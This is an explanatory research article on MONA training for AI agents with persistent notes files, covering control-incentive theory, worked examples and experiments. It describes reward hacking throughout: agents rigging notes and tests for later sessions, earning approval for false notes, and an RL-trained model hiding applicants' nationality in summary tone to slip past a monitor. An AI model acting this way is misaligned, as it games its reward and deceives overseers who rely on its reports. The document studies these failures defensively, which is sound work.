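# Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval for Agents with Persistent Memory

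## How MONA trains an agent, and what persistent memory adds

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a method for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed it at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025) to guard against agents learning long plans for earning reward their designers never meant to give. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The action's actual results several steps later do not affect its training.

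Some agents now keep notes that they read in later sessions, which lets them affect their own later behaviour. MONA's protection comes from cutting one particular connection between present actions and later ones. Whether it still works for an agent with memory depends on which connection the training cuts and which ones remain.

### A coding agent with a notes file

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs in a software project, works in sessions. The conversation disappears when a session ends, but the agent can save text to a notes file that is loaded at the start of the next session. One task takes two sessions. In the first, the agent writes tests for a new feature and leaves a note about them. In the second, it reads the note and writes the code that has to pass the tests.

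The agent's policy determines which action it takes in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the network with its current weights. The situation, including the project's files and the notes, is the state. Reward is the number that training assigns to a piece of behaviour, such as the share of tests that the code passes. Training is divided into episodes, which are series of steps after which training resets the environment and stops counting reward. The total reward over an episode is the return.

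Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions led to a reward. If the code in the second session passes every test, that may be partly because of the tests the agent chose in the first session. Ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL) deals with this by crediting each action with all the reward that follows it in the episode.

The designer largely decides how much behaviour counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the agent receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could adapt to. A step can be a chat message, a tool call (one command to an outside program) or an hour of unsupervised work. In the example, each session is one step, so the episode has two steps.

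Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns high reward by itself. The coding agent does this if, in the second session, it writes a program that recognizes each test input and prints the expected output. A chatbot does it by flattering the user. In multi-step reward hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues define it, a policy achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient. The coding agent does this if it writes ten copies of one trivial test, leaves a note of which case they cover, and in the next session writes code that handles only that case. It needs both steps, because such code would fail thorough tests, and the trivial tests gain the agent little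 until it writes code to match.

MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking. In *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah justify this limit by assuming that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long sequence, and that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous. The reasons are plausible: a sequence offers more options than a single action, its early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and it can end in situations no human has experienced. But the first assumption weakens as steps grow, and the paper acknowledges that a very long or very consequential single step is also hard to evaluate.

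### The objective

Ordinary RL looks for the policy that makes the best choice at each step once all later rewards count as well:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(r(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi(s_i)$ is the action it selects in that state. The function $r$ gives the reward for an action in a state, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the ways the rest of the episode could go, given the policy and the environment's chance events.

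Purely myopic (short-sighted) training deletes the sum:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\,r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$$

This is the same as setting $\gamma=0$. An agent trained this way has no reason to write good tests, unless something rewards the tests as such in the session where it writes them. MONA supplies that something by splitting the reward into two parts:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

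The first part, $r^{I}$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^{A}$, is the approval: the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must form that estimate without observing what the action leads to. (There are many ways to produce such an estimate, from a human rater to a research project, and they differ in how safe they are.)

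In an invented example, thorough tests with an honest note earn 0.8 in the first session, and the code then earns 0.6 because thorough tests are hard to pass. Ten copies of a trivial test, with a matching note, earn 0.7 in the first session because the overseer finds them slightly odd, and the code then earns 1.0. With $\gamma=1$, ordinary RL reinforces the trivial tests because their total reward is higher, at 1.7 versus 1.4. MONA reinforces the thorough tests because their first-session reward is higher, at 0.8 versus 0.7. This works even if the overseer doesn't uncover the scheme, as long as it rates the first half slightly lower.

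If the overseer had scored both sets of tests at 0.8, however, MONA's training would not have favoured either. Daniel Filan pressed this point in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of the method's inventors. Lindner answered that whether the agent wrote trivial tests would then depend on its habits from before the training. He expects real overseers to have at least a faint preference for the better option. MONA therefore removes the reward for setting up a later hack, but penalises the setup only if the overseer happens to score it lower.

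An agent trained on one step at a time can still behave well over the long term. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results for the case where the approval exactly equals the future reward that a reference policy would collect after the action. If the reference policy is an expert, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because choosing the best action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards is a standard way to improve a policy. If the reference policy is optimal, the MONA agent is too. No real overseer is that accurate, so these results show only that the one-step objective does not itself rule out good long-term behaviour.

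The optimization horizon is the number of steps ahead whose rewards can influence the training of the present action. In MONA it is one. A designer can also choose an intermediate horizon, which the paper calls M-step myopia, in which the agent learns from the real rewards of the next M steps and the overseer forecasts only what comes after them. This sets a hard limit, whereas a discount reduces the weight of distant rewards gradually. A longer horizon usually gives a more capable agent with more room for multi-step reward hacking, but not always. In a small decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent looking one step ahead collects 91 points in total, while an agent looking two steps ahead collects −91 because the worse path looks better at its second step. Horizons above one also complicate the analysis, because rewards past the limit still shape the agent's later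 actions, which affect the return that the present action receives.

### How the training works in practice

Most language-model agents learn by some form of policy gradient. The agent plays through an episode, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that each action becomes more or less probable according to the credit it received. In its simplest form the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{i} R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

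where $a_i$ is the action taken at step $i$, the gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely, and $R_i$ is the credit. In ordinary RL, $R_i$ is the discounted sum of every reward from step $i$ to the end.

MONA keeps this procedure but changes the data that goes into it. Farquhar and colleagues first let the agent play through a whole episode. They then cut the recorded trajectory into one-step sub-episodes, add the approval to each step's reward if it is not already included, and run a regular policy-gradient update. Since each sub-episode ends after one action, $R_i$ reduces to $r^{I}+r^{A}$ and includes no later reward. In their language-model experiments, a single score for each step served as both reward and approval, and MONA and ordinary RL received the same scores.

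MONA splits the episode into sub-episodes only after the episode ends, so the coding agent's second session still opens with the note from its first. Training still teaches the agent what to do with a note it finds, but the reward that the note helped to earn never counts towards the decision to write it. However, because both sub-episodes update the same weights, what the model learns from reading notes could still affect how it writes them as a side effect.

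The designer also has to choose how long each step is. In the interview with Filan, Lindner said that instead of letting an agent work on a research task for a day and scoring the final result, one might let it work for an hour and ask whether its approach is good. He would choose the longest step within which the model could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people could not recover from. Steps can also be too short. When a commenter on the blog post imagined an overseer judging every click of a computer-using agent, the reply was to bundle perhaps a hundred such actions into one step.

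The step size determines which memory notes MONA affects. If each tool call is a step, a note that the agent writes and then reads half an hour later crosses many step boundaries, and the agent gets no credit for writing it based on what happens afterward. If the whole session is a step, the agent writes and reads the same note within one step, so a scheme that uses the note is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent.

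### Two sources of foresight

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train an agent to act for the future in two ways, which Farquhar and colleagues call foresight-via-optimization and foresight-via-reward. Most of the power of ordinary RL comes from the first. Training credits earlier actions for later rewards, so it discovers which early actions lead to more reward, whether or not anyone understands why. With foresight-via-reward, the person who sets the reward thinks ahead and scores an action higher because it looks useful for later. The agent then learns to act for the future only in ways that made sense to that person.

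MONA's foresight comes entirely from the reward and not from optimization, which limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo baffled expert observers with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have learned such a move, since its foresight surprised humans. Filan, who follows computer Go, was not convinced by this example, because Lee did not treat the move as a blunder and commentators half understood it once it was played. He thinks some of the openings that Go programs have discovered are better examples, because a human sees their point only after playing them out for about ten moves. How much capability MONA gives up therefore depends on how much better people are at judging ideas than at coming up with them. Lindner is optimistic about this, and said he often recognizes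 a student's research proposal as excellent even though he couldn't have come up with it himself.

This drawback is why MONA's developers do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose reward hacking they consider mostly detectable and fixable. They designed MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow.

### Approval before MONA

Training on approval predates MONA. Early systems such as TAMER (2008) learned from a human who rated the overall desirability of each action rather than its immediate payoff. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Since the rating includes the overseer's view of the consequences,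 the agent does not need to pursue those consequences itself.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built and tested agents along these lines. They studied tampering, where an agent interferes with the channel that delivers its feedback. An agent that learns from approval one step at a time can still tamper if a single action both corrupts the channel and collects the corrupted score. To prevent this, they drew two actions independently from the same policy in each state. The agent executes one and receives feedback only on the other. If the executed action inflates the feedback for every action equally, the inflation favours none of them on average. The proof depends on this equal inflation, which many realistic kinds of tampering would violate.

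They tried this in a simulated 3D world where the agent gathers apples and its feedback is stored in the positions of movable blocks. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. A policy-gradient agent trained myopically on approval did so in 18%, and a decoupled version of it in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback did not depend on the blocks. The 18% figure is the most informative for MONA, which optimizes one step at a time but does not decouple. Agents trained on approval alone tampered when blocks lay along their route to the apples, but did not act to create chances to tamper. The evidence is encouraging but thin. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, each result averages two training runs, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect of myopia probably varies with how much a single action can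 do.

Process supervision is the method most closely related to MONA and most easily confused with it. In 2022 and 2023, two groups of researchers trained language models on mathematics problems with feedback on each step of the working, not just the final answer. Some people in AI safety had used the term "process supervision" for a scheme essentially identical to MONA. According to Lindner, it later came to mean feedback on individual steps while training still optimizes the sum of all the rewards.

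That version does not give MONA's protection. If the coding agent receives one score for its tests and another for its code, and the code score still flows back to the first session, the agent learns to write tests that look acceptable but are easy for its code to pass. The step-level score then rewards it for hiding the scheme well. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where ordinary RL produced multi-step hacks despite scores at every step. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether MONA was simply process feedback without outcome feedback. The reply was that there are two nearly independent choices: what the feedback is based on, and whether reward from later steps is passed back to earlier ones. The paper was mainly about the second. MONA also restricts the first, because a step score computed from later results would still make the earlier action's reward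 depend on them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies widely use to make chatbots helpful, developers typically optimize one response at a time against a model of what human raters prefer. Lindner called this "kind of MONA already", but the difference begins to matter once developers train agents over long tasks.

### What can persist from one step to the next

Persistent state is anything an agent can change that its later steps or sessions will encounter. MONA determines which actions training reinforces, but it leaves in place everything the agent has written or altered.

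Within a session, the most immediate form of memory is the context, which is the text the model has received and produced so far and uses to produce more. A plan that the coding agent states at the start of a session is still available an hour later. But the context has a size limit, and when a long session in the coding tool Claude Code approaches it, the software can compact the conversation by replacing it with a summary. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), the summary may omit a detail that the agent still needs, but the software reloads the stored notes from disk.

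An agent also leaves changes in the world, such as the tests from the first session, an edited configuration file, an installed program or an email to a colleague. These can affect later reward even if they contain no message. In the apple-gathering world, moving one kind of block corrupted the feedback for the next moment only, while moving the other kind corrupted it for every moment afterwards.

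The weights also persist, but the agent does not write to them. The training procedure updates them based on the agent's behaviour. Between updates the weights are fixed, so one session can affect the next only through text or the environment. With the same weights, a model can still behave quite differently after reading different text, which is known as in-context learning.

The persistent state considered here consists of notes, text that an agent stores for a later step or session of the same agent to read. The writing step stores the text, and the reading step acts on it. Saving a note changes the world, as editing a configuration file does. But a configuration file affects whatever program uses it, whereas a note is written for the agent itself to read later and can contain a plan, or an instruction to carry one out.

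Claude Code, made by Anthropic, has a memory of this kind. Anthropic states in its documentation page *How Claude remembers your project* that each session begins with a fresh context window and that two mechanisms carry knowledge between sessions. The user writes one set of files, which holds instructions such as coding standards. The model, Claude, writes the other through a feature called auto memory, which an earlier version of the page describes in more detail. Claude's notes contain things like build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. They are stored on the user's machine in one folder per project, which parallel working copies of the project share. The feature is on by default, and the user can switch it off.

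The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes for Claude at the start of every session. A line near the top of the file therefore reaches every later session on that project, including sessions about unrelated tasks. Claude is not forced to follow that line, since Anthropic describes all such text as context, not enforced configuration, and tells users who need to be certain an action is blocked to use a separate mechanism.

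Claude also decides what to save, and in some sessions it saves nothing. It saves information that it expects to be useful in a future conversation. Approval in MONA's objective stands for the same kind of forecast. If a developer trained this note-taking with MONA, the overseer would have to predict each note's usefulness before any later session had opened the file.

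## The argument that MONA removes the incentive to write notes for later reward

If an overseer scores a note before any later session opens it, the overseer cannot reward the note for what happens afterwards. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about which parts of the world a MONA agent has an incentive to control. The theorem is stated only in terms of states, actions and rewards, but it extends to notes if the agent's memory counts as part of the state. It shows what the agent has an incentive to control, which is weaker than showing what the agent will write.

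### Causal influence diagrams

The theorem relies on causal influence diagrams, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used to predict how a system trained on a given objective will behave. A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, which run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent maximizes), and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow into a decision comes from something the agent can observe when it chooses.

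Their running example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the system can earn more reward by changing opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this redesign as a special case of MONA, with predicted clicks as the approval and no reward from the environment.

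An agent has a control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way to raise the reward it is trained on. (Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive.) Formally, there is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid o\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid o\big]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. Here $o$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its total utility. $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take under decision $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same in every other respect. In the example, the right-hand side is the number of clicks that the system's usual posts receive. The left-hand side is the number that the same posts would receive from a user with the opinions that other posts would have produced. If the numbers differ,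 the system has an incentive to control opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Without such a chain, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, so replacing $X$ by $X_d$ makes no difference. Conversely, they show that in any diagram with such a chain, the relationships between variables can be chosen so that the incentive exists. A chain therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. The argument for MONA uses the first half of the result, that the absence of a chain rules out the incentive whatever the quantities are.

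### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

Theorem 3.1 compares the control incentives of an ordinary RL agent and a MONA agent when each chooses action $a_i$. In the theorem's diagrams, $s_i$ is the state that $a_i$ produces, whereas in the training objective it was the state in which the agent acts. The ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on every state from $s_i$ to the end of the episode and every reward from $r_i$ onwards. The MONA agent has a control incentive on $s_i$, the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$, but not on any later state or reward.

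The proof consists of tracing arrows. In ordinary RL every reward from step $i$ onwards is a utility for the present decision, and for each later step $j$ there is a chain

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

that passes through all the states in between. By the criterion, the diagram admits a control incentive on each of them. In MONA the only utilities are the immediate reward and the approval for the present step, and the action reaches both of them through $s_i$ alone. The action still affects what comes later, exactly as before. But no arrow leads from a later state or reward back to either utility, so the diagram admits no incentive to control them.

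The criterion applies to one decision at a time. Applying it to an episode with several decisions requires specifying a policy for the later ones, which turns those decisions into ordinary nodes. For the coding agent's first session, the second session is then part of the environment, like any other program that will read the notes file. Ordinary RL rewards the first session for steering the second, and MONA does not.

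### Adding memory to the state

Researchers have treated an agent's notes as changes to its environment since well before language models. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling borrowed the word "stigmergy" from the study of insects, where it describes how the results of an insect's activity prompt further activity. In one of their test problems, a cart shuttles between loading and unloading points but cannot see whether it is loaded. With a single bit of memory that it can set and clear, the cart can learn to drive in the right direction, even though its policy responds only to its current observation.

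Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) generalized this idea in *The act of remembering*. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and its current memory, then chooses one action in the world and one on the memory. The next memory depends on the old memory, the action on the memory and what has just happened in the world. They prove that the environment and memory together form a standard decision problem with partly hidden states, in which the memory is part of the state. The proof of Theorem 3.1 does not depend on what a state contains, so the theorem also holds when the state includes memory.

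Let $x_i$ be the surroundings after step $i$ and $m_i$ the contents of memory, so that $s_i=(x_i,m_i)$, and let $w_i$ be the agent's write. In ordinary RL a chain runs

$$w_i\to m_i\to s_{i+1}\to r_{i+1}$$

because the note changes what the next session does, and what the next session does earns reward. In MONA the chain from the write ends early, at $w_i\to m_i\to r_i^A$. The agent has no incentive to control the next session through the note.

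The agent still has an incentive to control the note, because $m_i$ is part of the state that the write immediately produces, and the approval depends on that state. Its remaining incentive is to write whatever earns approval, which Farquhar and colleagues point out includes misleading the overseer about how useful an action will be. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks shows how an agent could do this with a note. The agent must press a button to switch off a force before it can easily reach a cookie, and it can record in one bit of memory whether the force is off. If it records "off" too early, it estimates that its situation is more promising, although nothing in the world has changed. If a developer used a similar estimate as the approval, the agent would earn approval for a false note. This would be single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not address.

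The line between memory and surroundings is not always clear. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible path. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward when it could see the shortest path than an agent with 64 did without seeing it. In another experiment, the path formed as the agent moved around. The agents used the path in place of internal memory, although nobody had given them a memory to write to or rewarded them for leaving a trail. A developer may therefore be unable to list everything an agent uses as memory. Theorem 3.1 applies without such a list because it covers the entire later state.

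*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method. It removes an agent's incentive to control the delicate parts of the state, where reward is hard to specify and deliberate damage is easy, but leaves its other incentives in place. For the coding agent, this could remove long-horizon optimization for the notes while keeping it for the project's files. Training would credit each action with the reward it would have led to if the notes had been as they are under some default action. The developer would have to separate the delicate parts of the state from the rest. They would also need a trustworthy causal model of how notes affect later work, because beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot in general determine that reward. MONA requires neither, because it gives up long-horizon optimization altogether.

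### Four premises

For an agent with a notes file, the conclusion depends on four premises.

1. Every write is a step with its own reward.
2. That reward does not depend on how the note is later used.
3. No other process credits the note for later results.
4. The agent's behaviour follows what training reinforced.

The write must be rewarded separately because the diagram has to represent it as a decision whose utilities are known. Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. Saving can be a separate action, which uses up a step, or the agent can update its memory alongside each ordinary action. Either is compatible with MONA, as long as the agent writes the note in one step and reads it in a later one.

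Under the second premise, later states have no causal effect on the approval, though the two can still be correlated. A good overseer will usually give higher approval to notes that turn out to be useful, because the overseer has read each note and thought about what a later session could do with it. The premise fails if the overseer waits to see what that session does, or runs a copy of it to find out.

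Even if the step rewards exclude later reward, other training can still reinforce a note because of its later effects. Suppose a developer collects the episodes with the best final scores and trains the model to imitate them. This reinforces every note in those episodes, including any that set up a hack. A diagram of the MONA update alone would not show this problem, because the imitation training happens outside the update. Such failures are more likely when notes persist beyond the episode in which the agent wrote them.

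If these three premises hold, the MONA diagram accurately describes the training. The fourth is needed to draw conclusions about how the agent will behave, because an agent could have goals of its own or learn a new strategy from its notes while its weights stay fixed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

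### An honest note and a rigged note

In an invented example, the coding agent can end its first session with one of two notes. For simplicity, approval is the only reward in that session, and future rewards are not discounted. The honest note describes thorough tests and gets an approval of 0.8, but the agent earns only 0.5 in the next session because thorough tests are hard to pass. The rigged note describes the few cases that a weak set of tests covers, so that the agent can write code for those cases alone. It gets an approval of 0.7, and the agent earns 1.0 in the next session.

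Let $p$ be the probability that the agent writes the rigged note, and suppose that a single weight $\theta$ controls it through the usual S-shaped curve, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. On average, a policy-gradient update to the writing step changes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{rigged}}-R_{\text{honest}})$$

where $R$ is the credit each note receives. Ordinary RL credits the notes with 1.7 and 1.3, so the difference is +0.4 and rigged notes become more common. MONA credits them with 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference is −0.1 and they become rarer. MONA's push towards honesty is only a quarter as strong as ordinary RL's push towards rigging, but it points in the right direction from the start.

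| Training | Credit for honest note | Credit for rigged note | Which note training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 1.3 | 1.7 | Rigged |
| MONA | 0.8 | 0.7 | Honest |
| MONA with both approvals at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Neither |
| MONA with the next session's reward added to the approval | 1.3 | 1.7 | Rigged |
| MONA with one update that credits both sessions as a unit | 1.3 | 1.7 | Rigged |

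If the approvals are equal, the difference is zero and training again favors neither option, so the agent's earlier habits determine its choice. Theorem 3.1 still holds because the agent gains nothing from the next session's reward, but a policy that always writes rigged notes is as good as any other by MONA's standard.

The table shows the extreme case, in which the overseer adds all of the next session's reward to the approval and restores ordinary RL exactly. If the approval includes only a fraction $k$ of that reward, the honest note earns $0.8+0.5k$ and the rigged one $0.7+1.0k$, so the rigged note earns more once $k$ exceeds 0.2. In the diagram, any $k$ above zero adds an arrow from the next session to the present approval, and with it a control incentive, but the incentive is too weak to change the choice of note until $k$ passes 0.2.

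An update that spans both sessions can be harmless or not, depending on how it assigns credit. MONA may process the two sessions in the same batch, as long as it computes

$$r_1\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{note})+r_2\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{code}\mid\text{note})$$

where $r_1$ is the approval and $r_2$ the reward for the code. The danger is an update that multiplies the first gradient by $r_1+r_2$. That happens if the software treats the two sessions as one long step, or gives every action in the batch the same total score. The overseer could be doing everything right and the agent would still learn to rig its notes.

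MONA can favour the rigged note even when all four premises are satisfied and the theorem holds. Suppose the overseer never looks at the next session, so no arrow runs from that session to the approval, but forecasts its score perfectly and gives the rigged note an approval of 1.0 and the other note 0.5. As Filan pointed out in the interview with Lindner, if the approval equals the expected future reward that ordinary RL would use, MONA amounts to ordinary RL. Removing the incentive to control the future therefore protects against rigged notes only if the overseer fails to foresee their payoff, or foresees it and disapproves of how they achieve it.

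### Effects without incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not guarantee protection against multi-step reward hacking, even with perfect optimization. A note can earn high approval for an innocent reason and also happen to set up a hack, which the next session can exploit by looking only one step ahead. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because few actions that look good at the time will also happen to prepare a damaging strategy. Only experiments can test whether such coincidences are that rare.

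Some of these effects could be systematic. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition leaves out side effects, so all optimal policies might change a variable in the same way without any incentive to control it. For example, if the overseer prefers short, confident notes, training will make the notes shorter and more confident. Later sessions may then check less of the earlier work, even though the agent was never rewarded for reducing those checks.

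Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add that removing an incentive makes a delicate part of the state safe only if that part is also stable, meaning that actions with no harmful purpose are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, and they say that nobody yet has a general way to prove that a system is stable. A notes file is not obviously stable, because a careless line near the top of Claude Code's notes reaches every later session on the project, and Claude may treat it as a fact or an instruction in each one.

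The theorem supports a conclusion about intention in a technical sense. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility. Its path criterion for intention is the same as the one for control incentives. An agent that maximizes MONA's one-step reward therefore cannot intend the later effects of its notes, though it can still cause them. If the agent maximizes something else, the diagram has the wrong utilities and the conclusion does not apply.

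### One set of weights for writing and reading

The theorem considers each decision separately, as though the agent could choose the best note without affecting how it writes code. In a language model, the same weights produce both, so learning to use notes can change how the agent writes them.

Nota and Thomas (2019) analysed a family of policy-gradient updates that includes this case in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*. With the discount set to zero, their update credits each action with its own reward and sums the results over the episode. MONA does the same, with approval included in the reward. Nota and Thomas prove that in some problems this update is not the gradient of any function. Training therefore does not, in general, steadily improve a single score, and the trained agent may not be optimal for the one-step objective.

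They also constructed a problem in which the update produces the worst possible policy. The agent passes through two states where its choice matters, and one weight sets the probability $p$ of the same action in both. In the first state, that action earns +1 and the alternative earns −1. In the second, it earns 4 points less than the alternative immediately, but the total reward from there to the end of the episode is 98 with it and −98 without it. The first state pushes the weight up with strength $2p(1-p)$ and the second pushes it down with strength $4p(1-p)$, so $p$ falls towards zero. The agent ends up with a total near −99 and takes the worse action even in the first state, where the better action earns more immediately.

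The same kind of interference could affect the coding agent. Suppose that exploiting weak tests in the second session earns 0.3 more than writing honest code, and that the agent is equally undecided about exploiting tests and rigging notes. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the push towards exploiting tests carries over to writing rigged notes, perhaps because the network represents both as ways of gaming the tests. The approval pushes against rigging with strength 0.1, and the carry-over pushes towards it with strength $0.3c$. Rigged notes then become more common if $c$ exceeds one third, even though the note's own credit is correct.

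This objection shows that correct credit is not enough, but not that MONA turns back into ordinary RL. Ordinary RL reinforces rigged notes because they raise later reward, and it will keep refining them as long as doing so raises reward further. The carry-over does not depend on whether a rigged note raises the next session's reward. In Nota and Thomas's problem, it made the total reward as low as possible. It could also help, if practice at writing honest notes makes the agent less inclined to exploit tests. Their problem is also an extreme case because it uses a single weight for every decision, while a large network can learn to behave differently in different situations. Separate weights for writing and reading would prevent the carry-over. In another small problem from the same paper, the two decisions have separate weights and the only reward comes after the second. With a discount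 of zero, training does not change the weights for the first decision.

Training can also connect two steps inside the network if they share a context. When a language model learns to predict text, an error on a later word adjusts how the network processes the earlier words. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) considers two ways a model could come to hold information at one word that helps with a later one. In "pre-caching", the network prepares information that has no use yet. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present word happens to help later as well. The experiments showed that a model can learn pre-caching on an artificial task. On ordinary language, breadcrumbs explained more, but pre-caching became more important in larger models. The comparison with MONA is loose, because these models were learning to predict text and not to earn reward. The findings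 still give a reason to start the second session from a fresh context that contains only the note, so that that session's updates cannot adjust how the network processed the first session's text.

Even with separate weights, the two skills would develop together, because what a note means depends on how the agent tends to write. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe how, for memory in general, the same contents can go with different states of the world, and the likely state depends on the agent's current policy. If the agent usually writes "tests done" after testing only simple inputs, its reading step can learn that "tests done" signals weak tests. Filan raised the possibility with Lindner that a first step could leak information by accident, and MONA would reward the second step for learning to decode it. Lindner agreed that this could happen with stronger training, and thought it more likely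 when the useful information is a single bit than when it is more complex.

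## Experiments in which an agent writes for its later self

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used MONA to train an agent that keeps notes from one episode to the next. The closest work on training agents to manage memory rewards a memory write based on what happens later, which is roughly the opposite of MONA's approach.

In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to maintain a memory of a conversation over as many as 32 sessions by inserting, updating and deleting entries. The writes in a session can earn two kinds of reward. The first depends on how well a fixed model answers questions about that session using the memory left after the last session, so a write loses reward if a later session damages it. For the second, the training procedure restores the memory from before a session, repeats that session several times and scores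 each resulting memory immediately. This second reward ignores later sessions, as MONA's would if each session were a step. But the method trains on both rewards together, and both measure how well a reader can use the memory, whereas MONA's approval is a forecast. Yan and colleagues wanted accurate memories and did not test for reward hacking.

Coding agents that learn to compress their own context are trained similarly. *SWE-MeM* (2026) describes the standard method as crediting every action according to whether the agent finally resolved the software issue. Its own method still bases credit on that outcome but leaves some badly judged memory actions out of the update. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a memory writer rewarded only for the immediate use of its memory did somewhat worse than one that also received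 moderate credit for later use, which suggests that short-sighted training may make memory worse.

The best available evidence on notes therefore comes from MONA's three experiments, where memory lasts for a single episode. In each experiment, an early step leaves something behind that a later step encounters.

### Loan Application: a summary as the only note

In Loan Application, a language model reviews a request for a $5,000 loan in two steps. It first reads the application and writes a summary of the relevant factors. It then reads only the summary and accepts or rejects the application.

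Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that the note had something worth smuggling. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if not, and then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is

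$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

With nationality, the agent could earn 1.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. A frozen copy of the same model monitored the agent by rating each summary for references to nationality and deducting up to 1 point. The agent had no private scratchpad, so the monitor read everything it wrote.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each training method five times. Both agents kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002. The agent trained with ordinary RL still scored well above 0.4, which it could not have done without using nationality, while the MONA agent levelled off at about 0.4. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary RL agent's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

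The ordinary RL agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English. It created a negative impression of other applicants by dwelling on missing information, such as credit history, which no application contained. The MONA agent's summaries tended to be more neutral.

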